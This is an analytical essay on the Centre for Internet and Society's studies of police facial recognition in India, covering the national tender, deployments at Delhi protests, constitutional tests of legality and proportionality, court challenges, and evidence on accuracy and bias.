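# The Centre for Internet and Society's research on facial recognition in India

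## The Centre, its studies and the police systems it examined

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) is an Indian non-profit research organisation, founded in 2008, that works on digital technology, law and public policy. Between 2019 and 2021 its researchers wrote a few works on facial recognition, software that turns an image of a face into a numerical template and scores how closely it matches another. They focused mainly on the police, who were then buying such systems one at a time while the Home Ministry planned a single system for the whole country.

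In date order, the works are:

- Aayush Rathi and Ambika Tandon wrote "The Digital Identification Parade", an article on the planned national system, for the Indian Express of 29 July 2019.
- In the same year CIS produced a study of closed-circuit television (CCTV) in Delhi, the kind of camera network on which live facial recognition depends.
- Basu and Sonkar (2020), in *Decrypting Automated Facial Recognition Systems (AFRS) and Delineating Related Privacy Concerns*, opened a three-part series on whether people can reasonably expect privacy from systems that pool images of their faces.
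- Hickok, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Facial Recognition Technology in India*, a report written with the University of Essex, surveyed the systems in use and the law around them.

CIS appears to have published no study of facial recognition in India since its 2021 report. Amber Sinha, who co-wrote that report with three others, returned to the subject in *The Landscape of Facial Recognition Technologies in India* (2024), but wrote it for the online magazine Tech Policy Press, not for CIS. The Centre's work on the subject is therefore concentrated in 2019 to 2021, though these dates don't show how active the Centre itself is in 2026.

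### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition starts with a photograph or a frame of video. According to Hickok and colleagues, the software measures features such as the eyes, the nose and the distance between the eyes and the chin, and converts the measurements into a template. It then compares that template with a stored one and returns a score, often a percentage, for the likelihood that both images show the same person. Sinha adds that the most advanced systems use deep learning, in which a layered network of simple units learns from labelled examples which edges and shapes to give weight to.

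Someone has to choose the score at which the software reports a match. Lowering this threshold produces more false matches, where the software reports two different people as the same person, while raising it causes the software to miss more true matches. No setting eliminates both errors. Bad light, a turned head, make-up and a distant camera also reduce accuracy.

The software can be used for verification or identification. In verification, or one-to-one matching, it checks a face against a single stored template, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. In identification, or one-to-many matching, it searches a database of faces to find out who someone is. Identification is harder because every extra record adds another chance of error. If, for illustration, one comparison in a million gave a false match, a phone would almost never open for a stranger, but a search of 10 million faces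 would return about ten wrong people. If the person in the photograph is not in the database, every match is false.

### The police systems in the 2021 report

Most of the police systems that Hickok and colleagues described were used for identification. Their account draws largely on press reports, parliamentary answers and, for two of the systems, a compendium of policing awards from FICCI, an Indian business federation. It is therefore good evidence of what police forces had bought and what the software was supposed to do, but much weaker evidence of how well any of it performed.

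In Punjab, police officers used the Punjab Artificial Intelligence System (PAIS) on their smartphones. They photographed suspects and searched the images against pictures of convicted offenders in the state's jails. The database also held names, aliases, parents' names, dates of birth, types of crime and the numbers of first information reports, the documents that open a police case in India. Basu and Sonkar, who name the start-up Staqu as the police's partner, wrote of suspects that PAIS "essentially tracks their public whereabouts". That seems too strong for the system described in the 2021 report, because a search on an officer's phone reveals where a person is at that moment. Tracking would require repeated searches or fixed cameras.

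Both the police and the public in Mirzapur, Uttar Pradesh, could use an app called Pehchaan. It used Microsoft's facial recognition software to compare faces with an "All India Criminal Database" and gave a confidence score for the match. Hotel owners could upload their visitors' details, employers could run background checks, and anyone could look up a person they had encountered. A private citizen could therefore learn that a stranger's face resembled one in a criminal database without a police officer checking the match.

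Unlike PAIS, which requires an officer to pick someone out first, the systems in Chennai and Surat use cameras to check every passer-by. Chennai's police began using Face Tagr in selected areas in 2017 to match live CCTV images against the state's criminal database. The software notifies them immediately when a face matches. Surat's police used NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC, first in areas with heavy foot traffic and mainly to find people with a history of pickpocketing, chain snatching and similar crimes.

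In December 2019, Delhi Police used facial recognition to screen the crowd at a rally held by the Prime Minister. This was the first known use at a political rally, according to the Indian Express report on which Hickok and colleagues rely. People entering passed through a metal detector gate, where a camera captured their faces and sent a live feed to a control room for comparison with stored images. The police had about 150,000 images of "history sheeters", a police term for people with a criminal history, and 2,000 of terror suspects. A third category, "miscreants", had no formal definition. The police had also collected images by filming protests in the capital over the years. They declined to comment on what action followed from the screening.

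Hickok and colleagues define history sheeters as everyone in the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS), which links police records across India, including missing people and unidentified bodies. Business Insider India reported that a ministry official used almost the same words in 2019 to describe who the planned national system would cover. The definition may come from a description of that system rather than Delhi's. If so, the make-up of Delhi's 150,000 is less certain than Hickok and colleagues suggest.

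### The national system and its two tenders

The National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB), a Home Ministry body, set out to give every police station in the country access to one searchable collection of faces. Sources disagree about when it released its first tender, the *Request For Proposal To procure National Automated Facial Recognition System (AFRS)*, and the document's own calendar of dates is blank. The 2021 CIS report gives July 2019, while Sinha gives 28 June. *NCRB's National Automated Facial Recognition System*, a page from the Panoptic project on facial recognition run by the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), an Indian digital rights group, has the NCRB releasing the tender on 28 June and issuing it on 3 July. The best-supported release date is 28 June.

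The NCRB wanted a central web application in Delhi that could handle 2,500 simultaneous users and 10 million images at first, rising to 50 million later. It would do one-to-one and one-to-many matching. Officers in the field would have a mobile app to photograph a face and get a result from the central server. Every 30 minutes, the system would receive new photographs from CCTNS and other projects in all 36 states and union territories.

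Besides police files, the list of sources included passport records, prison records, the immigration and visa system, Khoya Paya, a government portal for missing children, and "any other image database available with police/other entity". Officers could add pictures from newspapers, raids, sketches and members of the public to the criminals' repository. The system was also to take faces from an unlimited number of CCTV cameras, raise an alert whenever one matched a blacklist, and search recorded video from private organisations.

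The bureau was more cautious in the same document's passage on image standards, where it wrote that computer-based face recognition had "reasonable accuracy under controlled conditions only" and recommended also using fingerprints or iris images to remove duplicate records. Yet it required bidders to match one CCTV image against another, and it labelled both images in such a match "uncontrolled".

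On 22 June 2020 the NCRB cancelled this tender and issued a revised one. The project would now neither install CCTV cameras nor connect to existing ones. The revised tender replaced the list of databases with the phrase "dynamic police databases", according to Panoptic. The bureau also added images and videos from crime scenes as a source, and dropped the international technical standards it had required the year before.

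Hickok and colleagues argued that removing the list gave the government "carte blanche" over what went into the system, and that the crime-scene material might contradict the promise about cameras. The first point is partly right. The term "dynamic police databases" is undefined and so has no clear limit, but a natural reading excludes passports, which the first tender had named. *Use of Facial Recognition Technologies for Law Enforcement* (Arnold, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) quotes a tender version it dates to 2021, which covers recorded footage "of a specified period related to the scene of crime". So live alerts had been dropped, but police could still search the faces of everyone a camera had recorded near a crime.

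The revised text also included a request for "N:N" searches, which compare many faces against many. Arnold and colleagues take this to mean identifying several people in one picture, and note that no benchmark exists for it in the Indian context. They also found no requirement for third-party evaluation.

### The government's case

Ministers and officials have defended the national system mainly as a practical tool. In the first tender, the NCRB called facial recognition "a great investigation enhancer" for identifying criminals, missing children and adults, and unidentified bodies. It presented the project as part of modernising the police. It said that forces already held huge volumes of records and photographs, and that officers in the field wanted a way to use them. A central collection would let an officer in one state recognise a suspect from a photograph held in another, and would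 help the bureau spot patterns of crime that crossed state borders. Officials also pointed to a shortage of police. DW's *India setting up world's biggest facial recognition system* (2019) noted that India had 144 officers for every 100,000 people, one of the lowest ratios in the world by United Nations figures.

When IFF sent a legal notice against the project, the ministry replied that the system only "automates the existing Police procedure of matching suspects' photos with images stored" in police databases, according to The Wire's *Govt extends bidding deadline for facial recognition project a third time*. The ministry also cited a 2009 cabinet approval as its legal basis. The NCRB promised that the system would not connect to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number scheme, and that only police would have access, under a standard operating procedure. In March 2020 the Home Ministry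 repeated to the upper house of Parliament that the system would use only police records, according to Biometric Update's *India authorizes roll out of automated biometric facial recognition in police investigations*.

That last assurance did not match the tender then in force, which still listed passports and private video. The revision three months later brought the tender closer to what the minister had said. The government also changed which purpose it emphasised. Hickok and colleagues point out that the NCRB, in its reply to IFF, described the primary use as identifying unidentified and dead people, although the tender put criminals first and offered state police a "hotlist" for checking suspects.

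The claim about automation is true when an officer compares a suspect's picture with an album of mugshots. It is less convincing for 50 million images, because no team of officers could look through that many by hand for each suspect. The software would let the police do a kind of search they had never done before.

The search for missing children is the best-documented part of the case. After a Delhi High Court order, the city's police ran children's photographs through facial recognition software. It matched 10,617 children with missing-person cases from across the country, and the authorities had verified the identities of 3,202 of them when Hickok and colleagues wrote. Identifying more than 3,000 children is a considerable benefit. The other matches, about 7,400, had not been verified and could be right or wrong, so the software's accuracy rate cannot be calculated from these figures.

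### What has been built since

The tender process stalled. DW had expected a contract on 8 November 2019, but by January 2020 the NCRB had moved the bid deadline six times. Companies including Idemia, Thales and NEC sent questions about the revised tender, some about the quality of a database of 15 million facial photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric facial recognition contracts from Indian government for police and railways*. A tenth extension moved the deadline to 27 August 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Bids for India's national biometric facial recognition system pushed back*. No contract award or launch appears to have been made public since then, and Arnold and colleagues still called the system "proposed" in 2025.

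However, the network that would feed it is complete. The Home Ministry told Parliament that all 17,762 police stations in India were using CCTNS on 1 June 2026 (ANI, *17,762 Police Stations Use CCTNS*, 2026).

Police forces have meanwhile adopted facial recognition on their own. There is no official count of their systems. In February 2021 a Home Ministry minister told Parliament that policing belonged to the states and that the central government kept no data on their facial recognition systems. Sinha lists projects between 2019 and 2023 in about a dozen places, including Hyderabad, Bihar, Haryana, Odisha, Uttarakhand, and Jammu and Kashmir. According to Maurya's *Facial Recognition In India* (2026), an investigation that year by two groups of journalists, The Reporters' Collective and Investigate Europe, found several Indian law enforcement agencies and public authorities using software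 from one Spanish company. Bar and Bench's *Surveillance without statute* identifies the company as Herta Security and reports that its software is used on several thousand cameras.

Delhi has gone furthest in linking cameras. The News Minute's *Explained* cites an IFF estimate that the police network includes about 25,000 cameras, including those of the metro and the railways. The estimate covers all linked cameras, whether or not they recognise faces. ThePrint's *Facial recognition system part of safe city project for Delhi* (2025) reported that the government had told Parliament facial recognition would run on "identified" cameras. When the Home Minister inaugurated the latest phase in February 2026, the police said that 2,100 cameras with AI functions were working. Accounts of the database behind them range from 20,000 known criminals to about 350,000 criminal records.

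In July 2026 the police placed four facial recognition units at the entrances and exits of a protest at Jantar Mantar, a regular site for demonstrations in central Delhi. They said they were looking for wanted criminals, absconders and people with criminal histories who might "infiltrate the protest", according to The Pioneer's *Delhi Police deploy facial recognition system at Jantar Mantar* (2026). In August they told the Supreme Court that the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records there in a week, 92 of them with more than ten cases each. They said it created no profiles of peaceful protesters without records, according to Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* (2026). The police also described the people in the database as accused of serious offences. An accused person may never have been convicted and may not be wanted, so the 2,873 cannot be taken as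 a count of fugitives.

Police facial recognition continued to expand through the autumn. Delhi Police planned AI-equipped riot vans and another network of facial recognition cameras, according to McConvey's *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (2026). In late October, police in the southern state of Telangana launched a mobile app for searching faces (Crow's Nest, *Telangana police launch facial recognition*, 2026). The app works much as PAIS did in Punjab, but it searches 980,000 photographs and returns a match in about 15 seconds, according to a November 2026 report by the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy. That collection is roughly a tenth of the size the NCRB first specified for the whole of India.

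## Whether police facial recognition is lawful and proportionate

India has no statute on facial recognition, so the argument over police use of it is mainly constitutional. It rests on two Supreme Court decisions, both in cases brought by the retired judge K.S. Puttaswamy. In 2017, a nine-judge bench held that privacy is a fundamental right. In the Aadhaar judgment of 2018, a five-judge bench upheld most of the biometric identity scheme but struck down some uses.

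### The three-part test

Under the privacy judgment, the state may intrude on privacy only if a law permits the intrusion, the state has a legitimate aim, and the intrusion is proportionate to that aim. The first requirement comes from Article 21 of the Constitution, which allows the state to take away life or personal liberty only through a "procedure established by law". The Court had held in 1978, in Maneka Gandhi's case, that such a procedure must also be fair, just and reasonable, so the existence of a statute is not enough.

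Hickok and colleagues break proportionality into four components, which the Supreme Court set out in a 2016 case about medical colleges and approved in the Aadhaar judgment:

- The measure must have a legitimate goal.
- It must be a suitable way of furthering that goal.
- There must be no less restrictive alternative that would work equally well.
- It must not have a disproportionate impact on the person whose right it restricts.

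The Court used this standard to strike down a rule requiring people to link their bank accounts to Aadhaar. Preventing money laundering was a legitimate goal, but the judges objected to treating every resident as a suspect. They still let the state hold the fingerprints and iris scans of more than a billion people, so a measure is not disproportionate just because it affects many people. An Act of Parliament also authorised Aadhaar.

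Hickok and colleagues applied the test to the national system and found no law authorising it and no single aim. They noted that Indian authorities used facial recognition for purposes as different as boarding aircraft, taking school attendance and catching criminals. That range of uses is a weak argument against the police system, because an airport's reasons for scanning faces have no bearing on a police force's. Catching criminals and finding missing children are plainly legitimate aims.

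Their points on proportionality are better. The tender set no limit on how long the police could keep images and no minimum seriousness for offences that could justify a search. It also had no check against function creep, the use of a system beyond its original purpose. Even so, they concluded only that scanning large parts of the population "may be regarded as disproportionate".

### The cabinet note and the older statutes

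In its legal notice of 18 July 2019, IFF asked the NCRB and the Home Ministry to withdraw the tender, partly because no statute authorised the system. The NCRB replied that November that a 2009 cabinet approval made any further legislative or executive order unnecessary. The cabinet had approved a note listing automatic facial recognition among six planned policing projects, alongside fingerprint identification and crime mapping.

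Hickok and colleagues answered that a cabinet note is not a statute. The cabinet, as part of the executive, can approve a project but cannot give itself permission to restrict a fundamental right. The Aadhaar judgment supports this argument. The Court struck down demands by the central school board and the university regulator that students link scholarships to Aadhaar, because they had no basis in law. CIS's argument is strong, provided that facial recognition intrudes on privacy.

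Section 69 of the Information Technology Act might provide a legal basis for police facial recognition. It lets authorised agencies, including Delhi's police commissioner, intercept, monitor and decrypt information in a computer. The Act defines information to include images, so the section could cover CCTV footage, but it is less clear that searching the footage for faces counts as monitoring it.

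Hickok and colleagues contradict themselves on this point in the 2021 report. They first write that the Act does not explicitly allow facial recognition if it is a separate activity from monitoring. They then write that facial recognition should not be considered an extension of monitoring, and that the Act could therefore meet the requirement of legality. They probably meant that the Act could be enough if facial recognition *were* an extension of monitoring. They conclude more clearly that the state might collect footage from existing cameras under the Act, but could not rely on it to set up dedicated facial recognition cameras.

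The procedure under section 69 is a further difficulty for the state, because a permanent system with thousands of users would not fit its limits. A home secretary must normally approve each order, and may do so only when the agency cannot reasonably get the information another way. An order lasts 60 days, and the government can extend it to 180 days at most.

The Telegraph Act, which covers the interception of messages, raises the same doubt about what "monitoring" means. Under section 91 of the criminal procedure code, an officer could demand a document or "any other thing" needed for an investigation. Hickok and colleagues feared that police might use this broad wording to gather images from many sources and search them for faces. But a power to obtain a shop's recording of a robbery is much narrower than a power to scan everyone who walks past the shop. Parliament has since passed replacements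 for both laws, without adding a power to use facial recognition.

### Face photographs and privacy in public

The state has a better argument than the one based on the cabinet note. The three-part test applies only where there is an intrusion on privacy, and in the Aadhaar judgment the Supreme Court found no reasonable expectation of privacy in face photographs used for identification. The judges reasoned that people provide such photographs for passports, driving licences and examination cards, and that a photograph of a face reveals no information by itself. Basu and Sonkar (2020), in *Automated Facial Recognition Systems (AFRS)*, concede that this is "a huge boost" for facial recognition in India. If the finding covers police cameras, the state doesn't need a statute to satisfy the privacy judgment.

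Basu and Sonkar doubt that the Court's Aadhaar ruling reaches that far. The Court was considering authentication, in which people knowingly offer biometric details to prove who they are. In the privacy judgment, the larger bench had said that people do not surrender their privacy merely by being in public. One of its judges, Justice Chelameswar, gave the example of people who whisper in public, which signals a claim to privacy in a way that using a loudspeaker does not. Basu and Sonkar also cite *R v Jarvis*, a 2019 case in which Canada's Supreme Court held that students whom a teacher had secretly filmed at school could still expect privacy there. The Canadian judges considered, among other factors, the purpose of the recording and whether the person knew about it.

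Basu and Sonkar's main reply is the mosaic theory, the idea that many observations of a person can together reveal something private even if each one is trivial. In *Automated Facial Recognition Systems and the Mosaic Theory of Privacy* (2020), they imagine that one camera records a person on Street A and another records the same person on Street B within the next hour. Each recording alone shows a stranger on a street. Once software matches both faces to the same record, the police know who the person is, where they went and when. With enough cameras and time, the police could work out where that person worships, sees a doctor or attends meetings.

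The theory has some support in American law. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled against police who had tracked a suspect's vehicle by GPS for 28 days. It did so because they had physically attached a device to it, but five of the nine justices also accepted that long monitoring could invade privacy even on public roads. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that people can expect privacy in historical phone location records, which let the state retrace their past movements.

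But the justices said in Carpenter that they were not calling security cameras into question. Basu and Sonkar acknowledge that lower courts have since declined to apply the case to video surveillance, but they respond that an ordinary camera only records, whereas one with facial recognition compares each face with a database. That difference is real, but it does not establish how many sightings make a mosaic. Basu and Sonkar mention a 2019 American bill that set the threshold at 72 hours of tracking. A single scan at the entrance to a rally would fall well short of that, so the theory is more useful against a city's linked cameras than against one camera at a gate.

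The petitioners in the Aadhaar case made a similar argument to India's Supreme Court, warning that linking databases would make real-time surveillance possible. The Court rejected the warning because the Aadhaar authority said that data stayed in separate silos and that the scheme did not allow merging, so it never decided whether the state may merge such data. The NCRB's first tender would have raised that question directly, since it proposed combining police photographs with those from passports and prisons.

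Basu and Sonkar also discuss *Bridges*, a challenge to police in South Wales who scanned crowds for people on a watchlist. When they wrote, only the High Court had ruled, and it had found for the police. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August 2020, even though the police were subject to a data protection statute, a national code on cameras and published local policies. It held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force had not properly assessed the effect on people's data or taken reasonable steps to check the software for bias. However, it agreed with the High Court that the use had been proportionate. *Bridges* therefore helps critics of the Indian systems much more on legality than on proportionality.

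A later European case is closer to the facts in Delhi. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights to private life and free expression by using facial recognition to track him, according to Bar and Bench. None of these foreign rulings binds an Indian court.

### Three different conclusions from CIS authors

CIS authors agree that the national system endangers privacy but disagree on its legal status. Rathi and Tandon (2019), in *The Digital Identification Parade*, wrote that the system "violates the legal test of proportionality" because it would use constant surveillance to detect crime. Five months later, Basu and Sonkar wrote that no case law or legislation at the time could make such efforts illegal. In 2021, Hickok and colleagues wrote that without a statute stating the system's purposes, it is difficult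 to judge whether its aim is legitimate or its use proportionate.

The 2019 claim depends heavily on the first tender's use of live CCTV feeds, which the NCRB dropped a year later, so it is a better objection to Delhi Police's current use of live cameras than to the revised national system. It was also made in a short newspaper article that does not analyse each of the four components.

Basu and Sonkar's statement seems to wrongly put the burden on citizens to find a law that forbids an intrusion. Under the privacy judgment, the state has to find a law that allows it. Their statement makes sense only if searching face photographs is not an intrusion, a point they had conceded from the Aadhaar judgment and were trying to limit.

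The 2021 position is the most defensible of the three, because the lack of a statute is enough by itself for police facial recognition to fail the test. But the lack of a statute doesn't prevent a court from judging whether a particular deployment is proportionate when the police have stated an aim and described what they did, as they have in the litigation over protests in Delhi.

### Police identification and data protection laws since 2021

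Hickok and colleagues noted in 2021 that the Home Ministry was drafting a bill on the identification of prisoners, which they thought might provide legal backing for facial recognition. The bill became the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act 2022, which has been in force since August of that year. It lets police and prison authorities collect and store fingerprints, photographs, iris and retina scans, biological samples and behavioural details, according to Asianet Newsable's *Delhi HC notice to Centre on plea challenging new criminal data law*.

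The Act applies to people convicted of or arrested for an offence, people whom a court has ordered to give security for good behaviour, and people in preventive detention. A magistrate can also order any other person to give these "measurements" for an investigation. The police therefore have a much firmer legal basis than in 2019 for many of the photographs they search against. The Act does not cover the faces they compare with those photographs if the faces belong to people walking past a camera who are not under arrest or subject to any order.

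The Supreme Court refused to admit a challenge to the Act from IFF and the Criminal Justice and Police Accountability Project, according to Biometric Update's *Indian Supreme Court turns away challenges to prisoner biometrics, EC Aadhaar collection*. That refusal does not settle whether the Act is valid. In February 2026 the Delhi High Court asked the central government and the police to respond to a new petition against the Act from two students, who object to "disproportionate" collection (ThePrint's *Delhi HC seeks Centre's stand on plea against criminal law* (2026)).

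Writing for CIS in 2021, Hickok and colleagues thought a 2019 data protection bill could force the government to pass a statute on police facial recognition. The bill would have barred processing certain biometric data, to be specified by the government, unless a law permitted it. The government withdrew the bill, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 has no such clause.

The 2023 Act keeps the broad exemptions that worried them. Under section 17(2)(a), the central government can exempt any state body by notification, on grounds such as security or public order. A separate exemption for data processed to prevent, detect or investigate offences removes most of the Act's duties, but not the duty to keep the data secure.

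In any case, most of those duties are not yet in force. Under the timetable the government published in November 2025, the provisions setting up the regulator took effect first, and the main duties on notice, consent, security and deletion take effect in May 2027. People whom the police scanned at a protest in July 2026 could not rely on these duties.

### The challenges in court

An early direct challenge to police facial recognition is in the Telangana High Court. In 2021 police in Hyderabad stopped S.Q. Masood, an activist, told him to remove his Covid mask and photographed him. He feared they would add the picture to a facial recognition database, and argued that no law allowed them to use the technology. In January 2022 the court asked the state to respond. No judgment appears to have followed.

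The Home Ministry told Parliament in 2025 that Delhi's system operates under a police order of 9 June 2022, which allows officers to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals", according to The News Minute. The order has the same defect as the cabinet note, because the executive issued it. The High Court's earlier direction doesn't authorise identifying suspects either, because it concerned using the software to find missing children.

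Aishe Ghosh, a former student leader, petitioned the Delhi High Court over continuous filming and facial recognition at the Jantar Mantar protests in the summer of 2026. On 24 July, her lawyer argued that the privacy judgment protects people in public places, "even during a protest" (ANI, *Delhi HC Hears Arguments on Protest Surveillance, Right to Privacy*, 2026). The central government replied that police routinely film every protest, and called a claim to privacy in a public space "ironical" (Thapliyal, *'Claim Of Privacy In Public Space Is Ironical'*, 2026). That reply addresses filming but not software that can identify the people filmed. On 28 July, the judges suggested that Ghosh examine the police's procedures and the 2023 Act and then file a fresh petition (Prasad, *Jantar Mantar Protests*, 2026).

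The same day, A.A. Rahim, a member of the upper house of Parliament, petitioned the Supreme Court. Rahim (2026), in *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*, argues that no statute allows the police to collect biometric data at a lawful assembly and that the 2022 Act does not cover the people there. He asks the Court to stop facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law or, failing that, to require a data protection assessment before every deployment. He also cites a 2022 reply in which Delhi Police said they generally restricted the technology to missing persons, heinous crimes and dead bodies, a list that does not include screening protests.

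The Court agreed on 13 August to hear his case and joined it to earlier petitions, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest*. It also issued notice to the central government and the police commissioner (Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026)).

The police replied five days later, calling the system a "legitimate and proportionate" way to keep order and prevent crime, as Roy reported. They added that they already held the biometrics of people with criminal records under statute. Even if the system keeps no profiles of other protesters, it still has to measure every face it checks for a match. In Bridges, the English judges held that even this momentary processing engages the right to private life.

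On 3 August, a lawyer for the other side complained that the government had identified protesters only through facial recognition. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, representing the government, replied that it had also used social media "and other things", according to LiveLaw (2026). Mehta may have meant suspects in the violence at an earlier march, whom the police were tracing from camera footage. If he did not, his reply is hard to reconcile with the claim that the system searches only for people with criminal records.

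The police have the stronger argument on the first of the four components of proportionality, since public order is a legitimate goal. They offer the 2,873 matches as evidence that the cameras served it. But a match does not mean that the person committed an offence at the protest, as Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest* points out. People with criminal records also have the right to protest. Figures on wanted people arrested or violence prevented would be much better evidence.

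Rahim lists barricades, entrance checks, riot police and ordinary video as alternatives. These would help to control a crowd, but they would not pick out one fugitive among thousands, so they may not be *equally* effective. A narrower watchlist is a more convincing alternative. If the police were looking for wanted people, they could have searched only for those with outstanding warrants.

The fourth component depends on how much weight the Court gives to everyone else at the site. In *Malak Singh* (1981), the Supreme Court let police watch habitual offenders, but only discreetly, on recorded grounds and with safeguards against abuse. The police can use that ruling to defend a watchlist, but it does little to help them defend scanning people they did not suspect. Rahim says there were no signs or notices to inform those people about the cameras.

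At the hearing on 18 August, Mehta said that officers verify a match in the field before they act on it, while lawyers for the petitioners repeated that there was no law. The Chief Justice raised the possibility that a committee could give an opinion for the Court to examine, according to LiveLaw (2026). The Court appears not to have ruled on the system's legality by early December 2026.

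## Accuracy, bias and who is watched

CIS authors make three separate claims about unequal treatment: facial recognition software makes more mistakes on some faces, police databases over-represent some groups, and cameras watch some people more than others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial facial recognition software, combines the same three factors in a formula that predicts the number of false matches. The formula, given in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), multiplies measures of who gets searched, how often the software confuses members of each group, and who is in the database.

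### Errors on different faces

In their 2019 newspaper article, Rathi and Tandon cited research that default camera settings expose light skin better than dark skin. They added that developers might test software more on some groups, and so make it more accurate for those groups. Hickok and colleagues relied on a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which ran photographs of members of the US Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software. The software wrongly matched 28 of them with people who had been arrested, and a disproportionate share of the 28 were people of colour.

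This was a reasonable basis for concern, but the evidence was American and covered only one product. Hickok and colleagues measured no error rates in India, and called for research on bias and accuracy there. They listed skin colour, geography, religion and caste as factors that might affect the results. Because the software only compares what a camera can see, religion and caste would affect its accuracy only where they are associated with something visible, such as complexion, a beard or a head covering.

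Some of that research appeared within months. *Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya* (Jain and Parsheera, 2021) tested tools from Microsoft, Amazon, the Chinese company Face++ and the Indian company FaceX on 32,184 photographs of Indian election candidates. All four misjudged the gender of women more often than that of men, and the worst got it wrong for 14.68% of women. Even with a margin of ten years either way, the tools got the age wrong for between 14.3% and 42.2% of candidates.

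But Jain and Parsheera did not test matching, and a program can mistake a woman for a man and still recognise her in a second photograph. Their results are more relevant to another of Rathi and Tandon's fears, that the national system would also sort people into social categories and misclassify minorities. The results don't show whether that would happen either, because the election records did not give caste and the researchers thought guessing it from surnames would cause too many errors. Most of the photographs were also evenly lit and taken from the front, unlike street footage.

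NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) examined 189 face-matching algorithms using 18.27 million images. NIST's current tests of database searches include a South Asian group of people born in India and five nearby countries. In its December 2025 summary, NIST describes the leading algorithms as very accurate and increasingly tolerant of poor images, but says their error rates generally still differ between demographic groups. False matches are more common among Asian and African faces, women, the old and the very young, with some exceptions. At the same threshold, one algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

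These results support CIS's first claim in general, but they don't show which Indians are most at risk. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, so its South Asian figures cannot show whether an algorithm is less accurate for people from Nagaland than for people from Punjab.

They also weaken the argument about camera settings. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, under-exposing dark skin makes the software miss more true matches, whereas false match rates vary between groups even when photographs are excellent. One possible cause is that developers trained the algorithm on too few images of a group. Bad exposure might therefore help a dark-skinned suspect escape notice, but it does not explain well why the software would wrongly match an innocent person. Rathi and Tandon's point about uneven testing is a better explanation.

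Newer research has produced better test material. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of faces for auditing facial recognition in the Global South. *IndicFairFace* (2026) balances Indian faces by region, but it is meant for auditing models that process images and text together, which is a different task from police matching. No independent test of the software Delhi Police use appears to be public.

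Accuracy also depends on the age of the software. In slides from 2026, NIST's Patrick Grother showed broad gains in accuracy since 2017 and warned of the risk of using legacy algorithms. The ACLU's 2018 result is therefore weak evidence about the best products of 2026, though it may be more relevant to a system that a police force bought in 2018 and never updated.

### False matches in a large search

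The number of false matches grows with the size of the database. If one in a million comparisons produced a false match, a search of the proposed national system would return about 10 wrong people at its initial 10 million images and about 50 at the planned 50 million.

This arithmetic assumes that the software compares the photograph with each record independently. Many algorithms do, but NIST notes that some use methods that keep the false alarm rate stable as the database grows. A buyer would have to test the product to find out which kind it is.

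Differences between groups also grow with the size of the database. NIST gives an invented example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which the software falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. If the police searched it for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who were not in it, they would get about 200 false matches for the women and 8 for the men.

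The same reasoning applies to live cameras at a protest. At one false match per million comparisons, scanning a crowd of 10,000 people would produce about 200 false matches against a database of 20,000 records and 3,500 against one of 350,000, the lowest and highest figures reported for Delhi's database. These results are illustrative, and a stricter threshold would reduce them. Delhi Police said they had identified 2,873 people at Jantar Mantar, but with false matches possible on this scale, that figure is hard to assess without knowing the software's error rate and how many faces it scanned.

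### Who is in the databases

Hickok and colleagues base their second claim on prison statistics. Muslims, Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (the official categories for Dalit and tribal communities) made up about 39% of India's population but 55% of prisoners awaiting trial in 2015, according to the National Crime Records Bureau. They also cite a survey by the NGO Common Cause and a research centre, in which nearly 38% of respondents believed that the police falsely implicate Dalits in petty crimes such as theft.

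A skewed database produces skewed results even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. When police search for a face from a crime scene, the software can only match it to people whose photographs they already hold. Suppose that 55% of those people came from the three groups, as among prisoners awaiting trial, and that errors fell on records at random. About 55% of the people wrongly named would then belong to these groups, which make up 39% of the population. A member of one of them would be nearly twice as likely as anyone else to come under suspicion by mistake. Correct matches would be skewed too, because a first-time offender from a group the police rarely arrest would not be in the database.

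The prison figures don't prove that police databases have this make-up. They count people in jail on a given date, so a group whose members can't afford bail or a good lawyer will appear larger because its members stay longer. CCTNS also covers people who were never in jail, and CIS gave no breakdown of CCTNS records by caste or religion. Hickok and colleagues go too far when they write that the numbers demonstrate targeting by law enforcement. Targeting is one possible cause, alongside poverty, slow courts and differences in recorded crime. The Common Cause survey measured what people believe about the police, not how often false accusations happen.

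Rathi and Tandon wrote that the databases linked through CCTNS have colonial origins and include people without convictions whom the police found "suspicious" because of their tribe, caste or appearance. If so, some of the bias was in the records long before anyone bought facial recognition software, and more accurate software would not remove it.

### Who the cameras watch

CIS did its own fieldwork on the third claim. Rathi and Tandon (2019), in *Capturing Gender and Class Inequities*, studied CCTV in Delhi, where politicians had promoted cameras as a way to protect women after a gang rape in 2012. They held 50 in-depth interviews with six categories of people, focusing on women who lived in informal settlements:

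| Group | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Women using public spaces | 15 |
| Delhi Police | 11 |
| Commercial establishments | 8 |
| Residents' welfare associations | 7 |
| Government officials | 5 |
| Delhi Metro and its security force | 4 |

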